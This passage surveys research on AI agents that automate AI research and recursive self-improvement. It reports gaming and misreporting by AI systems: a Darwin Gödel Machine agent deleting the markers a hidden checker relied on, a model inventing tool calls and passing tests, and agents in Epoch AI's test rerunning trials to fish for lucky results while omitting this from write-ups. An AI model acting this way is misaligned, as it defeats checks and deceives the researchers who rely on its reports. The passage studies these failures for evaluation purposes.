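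Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own infrastructure, where Google Cloud reports that it found a better way of assigning jobs to machines. This recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made one important routine in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%, so the routine must have taken up only about 5% of that time. AlphaEvolve therefore sped up the training of the models it runs on, but by far too little to drive rapid self-improvement.

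AlphaEvolve also found a simpler circuit for Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. It does the same job as the original, which engineers can verify. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) says that the company now regularly uses the system to help design its next generation of chips, and that the system took two days to find better rules for managing fast temporary memory, work that had previously taken people months. These are Google's own figures, and Google has an interest in presenting the successes because it sells access to AlphaEvolve. But it also had to be confident enough in the circuit to build it into a chip, where mistakes are very expensive.

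The AI Scientist covers far more of the research process, and its results are harder to judge. The first version, from 2024, relied on code templates that people had written for each topic. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes a successor that doesn't need them. The new system generates an idea, then searches a tree of experiments in stages directed by a manager program. It builds a working prototype, tunes it, runs the main experiments, and tests which parts matter. It then writes the paper, including the figures and references.

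Sakana submitted three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system but not which ones. One paper's scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10 averaged 6.33, above the average acceptance threshold. Sakana then withdrew it, as it had arranged with the organisers. The other two did not reach the threshold.

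This showed that an AI system could produce a paper that passes as respectable workshop research. But workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference, and Sakana's own researchers thought none of the three papers was good enough to be accepted there. The researchers had also picked the three from a larger batch, so the result partly reflects human selection. *Nature* published a paper on the AI Scientist in March 2026. Sakana AI has since listed some failures from two years of building such systems, including changes that pass benchmarks but fail in actual use.

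### Problems without a quick score

Karpathy wrote that agents can work in this way on "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". Efficient evaluation matters because most attempts fail. An agent with a 3% chance of success per attempt needs about 33 attempts for each improvement. That takes less than three hours if each attempt takes five minutes. If each attempt took two weeks, it would take well over a year, leaving little time for repeat runs.

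Some fields have no such score. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve cannot handle tasks that need manual experiments, so they concentrated on mathematics and computing. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that complex biology, clinical medicine, ecology and social science often lack cheap, clear evaluators with little noise. A loop can still generate hypotheses in these fields, but it cannot reliably discard the bad ones, so people have to do that or wait for real experiments.

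AI research is somewhere in between. Training speed and validation loss are easy to measure on small models, but labs want to know what will work on very large ones. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) raises this problem about a public contest to train a model of 124 million adjustable numbers as fast as possible. Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in under two years, but METR thinks that what matters in training at this size is probably very different from what matters above 100 billion. In his project, for example, Karpathy tuned the amount of text that a small model processes before each adjustment, and later found that a larger model did better with twice as much.

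Other parts of AI research have no agreed score, even on a small scale. A lab that chooses between two research programmes may not learn for a year whether it chose well, and it never sees how the other would have turned out. Another language model can score ideas quickly, but this may lead to reward hacking, where the search finds ideas that the model rates highly, whether or not they are good.

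Karpathy would handle the problem of scale by having many agents tune small models, then promoting the best ideas to larger and larger ones, with people contributing "on the edges" if they wish. He calls this "just engineering". AlphaEvolve's series of tests already works similarly, and the 20 autoresearch changes held up when promoted once to a larger model. But each promotion makes a run take more compute, so a lab can run fewer repeats at the sizes it cares about most. The method also misses any idea that works only on large models, because that idea will fail the first small test.

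## Can such a system improve its own ability to do research?

Autoresearch and AlphaEvolve improve programs that do some other job. A system could also run the same loop on its own code, and each success might then make the next one easier to find. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a survey of such work, calls this process recursive only if the revised version also helps make further improvements. That is hard to achieve because a program written by people often still controls how the changes are made.

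Self-improving systems differ in what they change:

- The scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the prompts, tools and workflow of a coding agent and leaves the language model alone.
- The training data. In Multi-Agent Self-Supervision (MASS), a model produces examples of its own work and picks the best ones to train on.
- The weights, which are the model's adjustable numbers. The developers of Frontis-MA1 trained a model to propose better changes to machine learning programs.
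- The procedure that makes the changes. A "hyperagent" can rewrite the part of its own code that decides how to rewrite code.

Training data and weights overlap, since new data have no effect until training turns them into new weights.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs of Schmidhuber's original design with tests on coding benchmarks. Their first agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which stayed the same throughout the main run, and had only two tools: a command line and a crude editor that could show or overwrite whole files. The system then produced 80 new agents, each in five steps:

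1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of agents.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 coding tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest agents get another 140.
5. Any child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

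The chance of choosing a particular parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *c*)

where *a* is the share of tasks the agent solved and *c* is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solves 40% and has no children gets about 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to choose it. This directs attempts towards promising agents that it has neglected.

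The score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. A separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the changes were ones a human engineer might make, such as adding an editor that replaces a specific piece of text, or making several attempts at a task and choosing among them. Keeping weaker agents helped. A version that always built on the highest scorer reached 39.7% on SWE-bench, and one that always built on the newest working agent reached 23%.

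Zhang and colleagues also found a clear case of reward hacking when they gave the system a different goal. With very long inputs, Claude sometimes made up a tool call and its result, for example reporting that tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers' code added special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. A hidden checker then searched the model's ordinary text for these markers, which would appear there only if the model was imitating a tool call.

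One agent got a perfect score of 2 after two rounds of changes by removing the markers, which it had been instructed to leave alone. Another agent made real progress on the problem and scored 1.67. Lenat had protected Eurisko's core by preventing the program's own heuristics from changing it. Here the agent could not change the checker, but it could remove the markers the checker depended on.

### AIDE² and its eight-day run

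AIDE², Weco's system for rewriting AIDE, comes from the same work by Srikanth and colleagues as the reward hacking rates for kernel code. In its inner loop, a research agent works on a set of AI R&D tasks, with a fixed budget for each. In its outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code and keeps the new version if it has a higher average score on hidden data.

In eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of the agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence on its own, because 99 useless rewrites would produce about four apparent improvements by luck. Two further runs accepted two and four. Tests on benchmarks that had played no part in the selection are more convincing:

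| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research code) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent clearly beat the starting agent. Its lead over the human-built agent is large on the programming contests but within the noise on FML-Bench. The weather result comes from one task with three runs per agent. The final agent also reward-hacked less on kernel code (32%, compared with 55% for the starting agent), although nobody had selected for this.

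Two of the main changes were prompts up to about 50 times shorter on some benchmarks and a search that divides its attempts among five strategies. Other additions did nothing. For example, one rule was meant to avoid choosing a candidate that scored high by luck, but when the researchers replayed it over the later tests, they found it had never changed the choice.

However, Weco's human-built agent did all the rewriting in the eight-day run. The research agent improved, but no improved version took over the outer loop, so the run by itself was not recursive in the sense used here.

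### Changing the model itself

*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses research tasks that have no reliable automatic score. Its method, MASS, uses one open model, Qwen3.6-27B, as worker, planner and judge. For each task, the model plans what each copy in a team of copies of itself will do and pass on. The copies carry out the plan, then the model compares the result with the best so far and revises the plan.

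Next, the model carries out the best plan for each task 18 times, ranks the results and trains on up to 15 of the top runs. The training examples leave out the plan, so the model must learn to organise the work without one. The new model then takes over all three roles and the process starts again.

On three research tasks that the new model had not trained on, outside models rated its work above the original's in 53.9% of comparisons after one cycle and 69.9% after two. It had also learned to hand work to a copy of itself, which it did in 87 of 110 runs without any plan in its instructions, compared with 1 of 110 for the original. Gains on public benchmarks were mostly smaller, for example from about 29% to 32% on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks.

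A model that judges its own work could reinforce its own mistakes. Lee and colleagues checked for this by comparing the model's judgements with those of stronger models. Agreement rose from 73% to 93%.

Frontis-MA1 avoids judging its own work by using tasks with measurable scores. Its developers built 5,758 of these tasks, trained the model on good programs, and then used reinforcement learning. The training also helped on a small set of scientific problems outside machine learning competitions, where it raised the share of tasks on which the model matched the best known result from 50% to 70% with the same search procedure. *Frontis-MA1* presents this as a step towards recursive self-improvement.

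### A test for recursion

Since higher scores alone do not establish recursion, a more direct test gives two successive versions the same job. Take some third agent *S*, and let *q*(*S*) be its score on fresh tasks. Version *n* tries to improve *S* with a fixed amount of compute, which has to cover testing the changes as well as proposing them. Over repeated attempts, its gain is

*G*(*n*) = average *q*(*S* after version *n* has worked on it) − *q*(*S*)

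Version *n* + 1 then gets the original *S* and the same compute. If version *n* produced version *n* + 1, and

*G*(*n* + 1) > *G*(*n*)

then the system has become better at making improvements. Suppose *S* scores 40%, and version 1 raises it to 46% while version 2 raises it to 49%. The gains are 6 and 9 points, so version 2 is the better improver.

The third agent makes the comparison fair. If each version worked on itself, the newer one would start with the easy changes already made, so a smaller gain would not mean it was worse at finding changes. Passing once would not guarantee that the next version would also pass.

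None of these projects ran exactly this test, but several came close.

Zhang and colleagues compared the Darwin Gödel Machine with a fixed version, in which the first agent made every change. The self-modifying system reached 50% on SWE-bench and the fixed one 39%. Of the 80 agents the self-modifying system produced, 41 could still edit code, compared with 26 for the fixed one. Both results suggest that later agents were better at editing agents. But the self-modifying run cost about $22,000 and the fixed one about $10,000, so they did not use equal compute. The two runs also built up different archives of agents, so they were not improving the same agent.

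The strongest positive result comes from *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The Darwin Gödel Machine always used the same human-written procedure to decide what an agent should change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues made this procedure part of the code that the system could edit. They ran the system on predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The system added a record of past scores and a memory of which changes had worked. According to one note in that memory, an earlier over-correction had caused a drop in accuracy.

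The researchers then took the part of each evolved hyperagent that makes changes, froze it, and had it improve a simple agent for grading mathematics solutions. After 50 attempts, the evolved improvers had raised the grader's median accuracy across five runs from 0 to 0.62. The original improver, given the same starting grader and number of attempts, had a median gain of 0. Improvers from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the first two tasks also gained nothing.

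This comes very close to passing the test, though the same number of attempts does not mean exactly the same compute. The size of the gain is misleading because part of it came from fixing the format of the starting grader's answers, which had caused it to score 0. When the researchers started from a strong grader built by people, 200 attempts raised its accuracy on the full benchmark only from 0.561 to 0.601. The advantage also shrank when both improvers could keep changing themselves. After 200 attempts, runs that started from the complete evolved hyperagents reached 0.64 and runs that started from the original simple agent reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evolved improver may have had a useful head start without being able to get much further.

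Srikanth and colleagues ran an "ignition test", starting six new 50-step runs from the agent that AIDE² had accepted at step 47. In three runs, this agent rewrote its own code. In the other three, Weco's human-built agent rewrote it. The average final score was 0.780 for the self-rewriting runs and 0.782 for the others. The self-rewriting runs reached their final range after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the others, but the researchers consider the result inconclusive with so few runs. The comparison was also demanding, because Weco's agent was stronger than the basic agent from which AIDE² had started.

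For MASS, Lee and colleagues had the original model carry out plans written by itself and by the once-trained model. The once-trained model's plans won 64% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Because the original model carried out every plan, this is good evidence that training had improved the planning. But the once-trained model had trained on eight of the 12 tasks, and the experiment did not compare it with the second trained model.

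The main Frontis-MA1 results compare the model before and after training, with the same search procedure and time limit. The trained model is clearly better at improving machine learning programs that solve competition problems. But its developers designed the training, and the results do not measure whether Frontis-MA1 would be better than the model it was trained from at training another model like itself.

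So there is some evidence of single-step recursion in narrow settings. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (November 2026) likewise concludes that existing studies have not yet established a full mechanism for turning progress on research tasks into lasting gains in research ability.

### What testing costs

The ignition test was inconclusive largely because of cost. To score each new research agent, AIDE² has to run it on a whole set of research projects, which costs far more than writing the agent's code. The researchers therefore used a cheap model, Gemini 3 Flash, for the projects and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.7, to rewrite the agent's code.

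Testing was also expensive for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. At that price, testing all 41 working agents would have cost about $14,000, nearly two-thirds of the $22,000 spent on the run, which took about two weeks. The researchers saved money by dropping agents that failed the first 10 tasks, but a good agent can fail such a small test by chance.

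Comparing improvers takes even more computation, because each data point is a complete run. Halving the uncertainty in the ignition test would take four times as many runs, or 24 in total. At the speed of the original AIDE² run, each would last about four days, and the researchers would then want to test every final agent on outside benchmarks. A loop can therefore accept changes much faster than anyone can show that it is getting better at finding them.

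Even with a better judge, a system still needs better ideas. When Lee and colleagues replaced only the judge in MASS with the stronger GPT-5.5, the search improved less than when they replaced both the judge and the planner. They concluded that the ability to propose good plans was limiting the speed of improvement.

### Why scaffold gains level off

A scaffold can help a model use abilities it already has, but many of the improvements, such as replacing a crude editor with a good one, can be made only once. The Darwin Gödel Machine began with a deliberately simple agent, so it had many such improvements to find. In AIDE², the original run and both sides of the ignition test all finished near 0.78. That may be close to the best a scaffold can get from Gemini 3 Flash on those tasks, although the noise makes it hard to tell.

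A better model can make some of this work unnecessary. On MLE-Bench, the final AIDE² agent scored within the margin of error of the starting agent when both used Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5. But in the programming contests, with equal budgets, Gemini 3 Flash with the improved scaffold scored 1,858, ahead of Fable 5 with the original scaffold at 1,796.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's results were similarly mixed. Its SWE-bench scaffold worked even better with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raising the score from 19% to 59.5%. The scaffold it developed for Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini barely helped that Claude model, whose score rose from 35.6% to 36.8%. Some scaffold changes help many models, while others probably just make up for one model's weaknesses.

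Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits their system. They argue that better models will not replace every part of a scaffold, since complex work will still need features such as external memory and several agents working in parallel. They also suggest letting the agent rewrite the code that trains its model, but they left this out of their own work because of the computation required. MASS and Frontis-MA1 do change the model, but people wrote the training procedures, and both models are far smaller than the leading labs' best models.

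Another answer is to improve the search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by the results of all its descendants. This could favour an agent with a modest score whose changes lead to better agents later, but it does not raise the limit set by the model.

Hyperagents can also edit their own improvement procedure, but the main experiments kept the tasks, the scoring and the method for choosing parents fixed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how far the system can improve, but say it also makes the experiments more stable and safer. If a hyperagent could rewrite its own scoring, it might find a better way to measure progress, or it might raise its score without improving, as the agent that deleted the markers did.

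## How well do AI agents do AI research under outside tests?

The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine, AIDE² and MASS tested their own systems. Outside tests give many models the same task, usually with a similar budget and a final score that the agents can't see while they work. This makes it easier to compare models and find weaknesses that a developer might not look for.

Several benchmarks for AI research appeared in 2024 and 2025. MLE-bench uses 75 competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build accurate models. In OpenAI's original tests, the best agent earned at least a bronze medal in about 17% of them. RE-Bench, from METR, compared agents with human experts on seven research engineering problems. The agents were ahead when both had two hours, but the experts were well ahead when both had 32 hours. PaperBench asked agents to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from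 scratch, and the best scored 21%. A 2025 speedrunning benchmark asked agents to reproduce successive records in a contest to train a small language model quickly, and they struggled even with detailed hints. Agents have improved a great deal since then. Frontis-MA1 reached medal level at a rate of 60.61% on a set of similar competitions, and Bakouch's agents have beaten a human speedrun record. METR moved the RE-Bench problems into a larger set of tasks, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that by January 2026 relatively few tasks in that set were still beyond the newest models.

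### How long a task can agents complete?

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do many of the tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

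P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β describes how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person just under seven hours.

Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and 6 hours in 2025. METR's old task set gave unreliable readings above 16 hours, so it needed harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used a new set and found that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

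The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. In the revised set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that were supposed to take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

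A 27-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can do any research task that takes a person 27 hours. Most of METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. The people METR times have little background on the task, so they are more like new hires than researchers who know the project. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes on its own research tasks.

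### Improving a known score

A research problem often has no right answer to check against. The aim is to improve something that already works, without knowing how much better it could be. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe a test of this kind from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. About 60 researchers contributed its 45 tasks, which cover ten areas, including choosing training data, designing model architectures and making models cheaper to run. An agent gets working code and up to 12 hours of computing on one H100, a common AI chip. It can check its progress as often as it likes, but Scale grades the final submission on a hidden test:

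score = (agent's result − baseline) / (best possible result − baseline)

On one task the baseline solves 11% of problems. An agent that reaches 74% therefore scores 63/89, or 71%.

Scale tested 13 models, giving each three attempts at every task. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 27.4%. The agents made real progress on infrastructure and post-training, but no model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived, because a system capable of it would at least have to be good at tasks like these.

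That conclusion is reasonable, but the percentages are easy to misread. A score of 100% means a perfect result, which may be impossible. For example, text is never completely predictable, so no language model can reach a validation loss of zero. If a task counts zero as perfect, cutting the loss from 3.3 to 3.2 earns only 3%, even though it would please engineers. This may explain part of the low pre-training score. Scale also only adds tasks that are still hard for leading models, so the benchmark leaves out work that agents already do well. The change between models is more informative. GPT-6 Astra scored 24.9%, almost five points less than GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI released the two within about a month of each other.

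Prime Intellect, where Bakouch works, compared agents with people in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which covers 153 runs with 18 models on one track of the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a model of 124 million adjustable numbers to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible, mainly by improving the optimizer. Each step adjusts the numbers once. The agents started from code that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was 2,600. Each agent had eight H200 chips, no internet access, and the information that a better method existed, but not the method itself.

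Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, which closed

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564/690 = 81.7%

of the gap to the human record. Other models did much less well:

| Model | Steps after about a day | Best result | Share of gap closed | Agent time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
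| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

Losses vary a little from run to run, so an agent could claim a false record by repeating a recipe until it got lucky. To prevent this, Prime Intellect required eight training runs for each record claim. The agent could not change the seeds, the fixed numbers that set each run's random choices. Prime Intellect accepted a claim only if the average loss was below 3.27859, not just below 3.28.

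To see what the extra margin of 0.00141 does, suppose that a recipe's true average is exactly 3.28 and that single runs have a standard deviation of 0.0013. The average of eight runs then has a standard error of

0.0013/√8 ≈ 0.00046

The recipe would pass only if its result fell about three standard errors below its true average. That happens about once in a thousand attempts, the rate Prime Intellect gives for its rule.

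Prime Intellect's strict rule may make the agents look slightly worse than they are. The public leaderboard had accepted the starting code at 3,250 steps, but the same code needed 3,290 to pass under Prime Intellect's rule. The human record of 2,600 steps was still awaiting acceptance on the leaderboard. If the record also needed 40 more steps under the stricter rule, Fable 5 would have closed 87% of the gap.

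The ranking of the models is less certain than the individual records. Prime Intellect launched at least three runs for most models, compared them after about a day and continued only the most promising. At that point, two runs of the same model were typically 54 steps apart, more than the 35 steps separating Fable 5 and Opus 5. Fable 5 also ran for three times as long as Opus 5. But this variation between runs is too small to explain the gap of hundreds of steps between the top and bottom of the table, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect gave every model's best run an equal budget.

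Stronger models also seem to help people with this sort of work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a speedup of about 1.8 times. But the pilot covered only one optimisation task, and it compared two models rather than comparing AI with no AI.

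### What strong runs did differently

Nearly all the models in the speedrun found the same winning ideas, such as limiting the size of each weight adjustment, keeping the learning rate high for longer and averaging the weights near the end of training. They differed mainly in how they ran and interpreted experiments.

Weaker models often rejected a whole family of ideas after one run, or discarded a gain because it was too small to set a record by itself. Some mistook their own programming errors for evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5, from xAI, twice abandoned a useful technique this way after scaling the numbers wrongly.

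Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, handled a similar failure much better. It tried an optimizer called SOAP and got a loss of 4.79, much worse than the roughly 3.31 from the existing method. It then built a tiny mathematical problem that reproduced the fault, found an error in how its code carried information from one step to the next, and fixed it. The loss fell to 3.57, which was still too high, so Kimi K3 dropped SOAP, but only after testing it with the bug fixed.

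The strongest models repeated borderline experiments on three seeds and used eight only when a record looked likely. They also revisited earlier decisions. Opus 5 set a record by retuning a setting after other parts of the recipe had changed, and Kimi K3 removed two techniques that had helped with its previous record but no longer helped. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful individually but useful together, which autoresearch's greedy search would normally miss.

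Agents in the better runs also paid more attention to noise. Prime Intellect's instructions gave an estimate of the noise that was slightly too high, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured it itself. These runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42 runs, the agent also found that repeating a recipe on the same seed changes the loss a little, but much less than changing the seed does. It could then compare two recipes on one seed and detect smaller differences without using more compute.

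This is evidence of some research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile questions and experiments. The agents had to decide which weak results deserved another run and which old conclusions no longer applied. But Prime Intellect had already chosen the problem, and one metric was enough to settle every disagreement.

### Inventing a method

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Bakouch had seen the same lack of novelty in earlier experiments, where agents could read other contestants' entries and may have relied on them too much. But removing internet access did not solve the problem. Prime Intellect is unsure whether the cause is the contest or a limit on what the models can do.

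People have made original contributions in this contest. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* cites Muon, an optimizer that came out of research on the NanoGPT code in October 2024 and cut the training time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. The contest has become harder since then because many of the best ideas are already in use. But Muon makes it less likely that the contest alone explains the agents' lack of new ideas.

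Epoch AI tested invention more directly by giving Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to develop a new post-training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that people had recently published and neither model had seen. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the only feedback on a model's program may be whether it passed or failed. As *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) explains, SDPO also uses written feedback such as error messages, which gives the model much more information about where an attempt went wrong.

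Neither agent came close to matching SDPO's improvement over the baseline. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method made training much slower and seems to be copied from earlier work. The figure fell to 15% when the methods were compared after similar training times and only gains within the rules were counted. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Even so, both agents submitted inflated results. They repeated almost identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Their transcripts show that they recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model during training). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them at all. Prime Intellect's eight-run rule would have stopped much of this, but Epoch AI had to check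 the work by hand to find the reruns.

SDPO was a demanding comparison, because it worked well enough to publish and many human projects with similar resources presumably produce nothing comparable. The test also used only one method, which is a small sample. Still, SDPO is a useful new technique rather than a rare breakthrough, and a lab that wanted to replace its researchers with agents would need them to produce something similar at least sometimes.

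### Judging what matters

Epoch AI gave its agents a baseline to beat, but in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave theirs only a research question and asked for a paper good enough for a leading conference. The questions came from two unpublished papers, one about the personas, or characters, that language models can adopt and how to control them, and the other about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The researchers who wrote those papers also wrote the questions, without hinting at promising approaches, and then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

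Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional credit for experiments. The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, so engineering problems did not cause the failure. Before seeing any results, nine of the 11 project collaborators who gave a prediction expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

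The agents began with sensible hypotheses, close to those the human authors had tried first. But they tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, took the failures as conclusive, and fell back on less ambitious ideas. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on tables tried a few ways of using the model's internal signals, then concluded that no such signal would help, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

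The agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which did not recommend acceptance in any of 15 rounds of revision. Its reviews included many of the human experts' main criticisms alongside minor ones. The agents treated them all as similarly important and mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. So the models could recognise serious faults in a finished paper, but did not use that knowledge to choose better experiments. It isn't clear how good the AI reviewer's judgement was, because it never saw a strong paper and might have rejected one too.

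Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, whereas Epoch AI did. If anything, the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up attractive claims too quickly. Different models may explain this, but the agents' goals also differed. Epoch AI's agents had a number they could raise by repeating runs, while an agent trying to answer an open question has no such number.

Two papers cannot represent AI research as a whole, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. They might also have preferred their own approaches. However, nearly all the same failures occurred when the project repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold. Anonymous peer review would have avoided some of the bias, but its decisions can be inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that about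 half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. One accepted workshop paper, like the AI Scientist's, is therefore weak evidence that a system can do good research reliably.

Other organisations have found similar weaknesses in judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI gave six models 11 of its own work tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch AI concluded that the models could "not yet" automate the job.

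### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the tests use different scales. Fable 5's 81.7% in the speedrun is a share of the distance to a human record, while RSI Bench measures the distance to perfection. If a perfect speedrun score required training a model in zero steps, saving 564 of 3,290 steps would score only 17%.

The tasks also require different abilities. Fable 5 is the clearest example because Prime Intellect and Epoch AI both tested it. It nearly caught up with people in Prime Intellect's speedrun but gained nothing on Epoch AI's SDPO task. Total computing does not obviously explain the difference. The speedrun's eight chips provided about 1,670 GPU-hours over 8.7 days, and Epoch AI allowed 3,000, although each experiment on its task may have needed more computing.

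Tuning suits agents because small improvements add up and each experiment shows whether the last change helped. An agent can have mostly mediocre ideas and still make progress if it tests enough of them carefully. A new method may score badly until someone finds the right version of it, so an agent that follows the score is likely to abandon it early. SOAP, for example, scored badly before Kimi K3's repair and even after it. On an open question, an agent must also decide what counts as good evidence and when to stop, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents were worst at these decisions.

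Tuning may still be important. Kirgis and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much progress in leading models depends on open-ended research and how much on steadily improving results on well-defined measures. If it depends mostly on improving those results, the speedrun is a better guide than the rejected papers to what agents could contribute.

### Small models and familiar answers

Prime Intellect doubts that methods from its speedrun would necessarily scale to larger models or be used in real training. Some do, such as Muon. Moonshot AI used a version of it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, thousands of times as many as the model in the contest. But Muon was an unusually deep contribution, and settings tuned for one small model are less likely to work on a larger one.

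The agents' way of working may transfer to larger models even if their recipes don't. Skills such as finding a bug before rejecting an idea are useful at any size. But repeating runs is much less practical with the largest models, so researchers have to rely more on judgement to choose the few experiments they run, and agents have done worst on tests of judgement.

The models may also have seen some of the answers, so high scores on these tasks may partly reflect recall. People have published solutions to many Kaggle competitions, and the speedrun agents could remember papers on optimizers even without the internet. Recall is a serious problem for claims that agents can discover things, but it hardly matters to a lab that just wants a faster training run, since applying published ideas is a normal part of research.

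Epoch AI also tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, two newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying where the method came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. The agents therefore had trouble making a known idea work, as well as coming up with new ones.

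Tests that rule out familiar answers are hard to repeat. Epoch AI needs a new method for each generation of models, and newer models came out before it had finished writing up the first test. Kirgis and colleagues need researchers who are willing to share unpublished work and spend days grading the result. Evidence about invention and judgement will probably keep coming from a handful of cases. Tests of tuning can be scored automatically, which makes it much easier to run hundreds of them.

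## How far has AI sped up research inside the leading labs?

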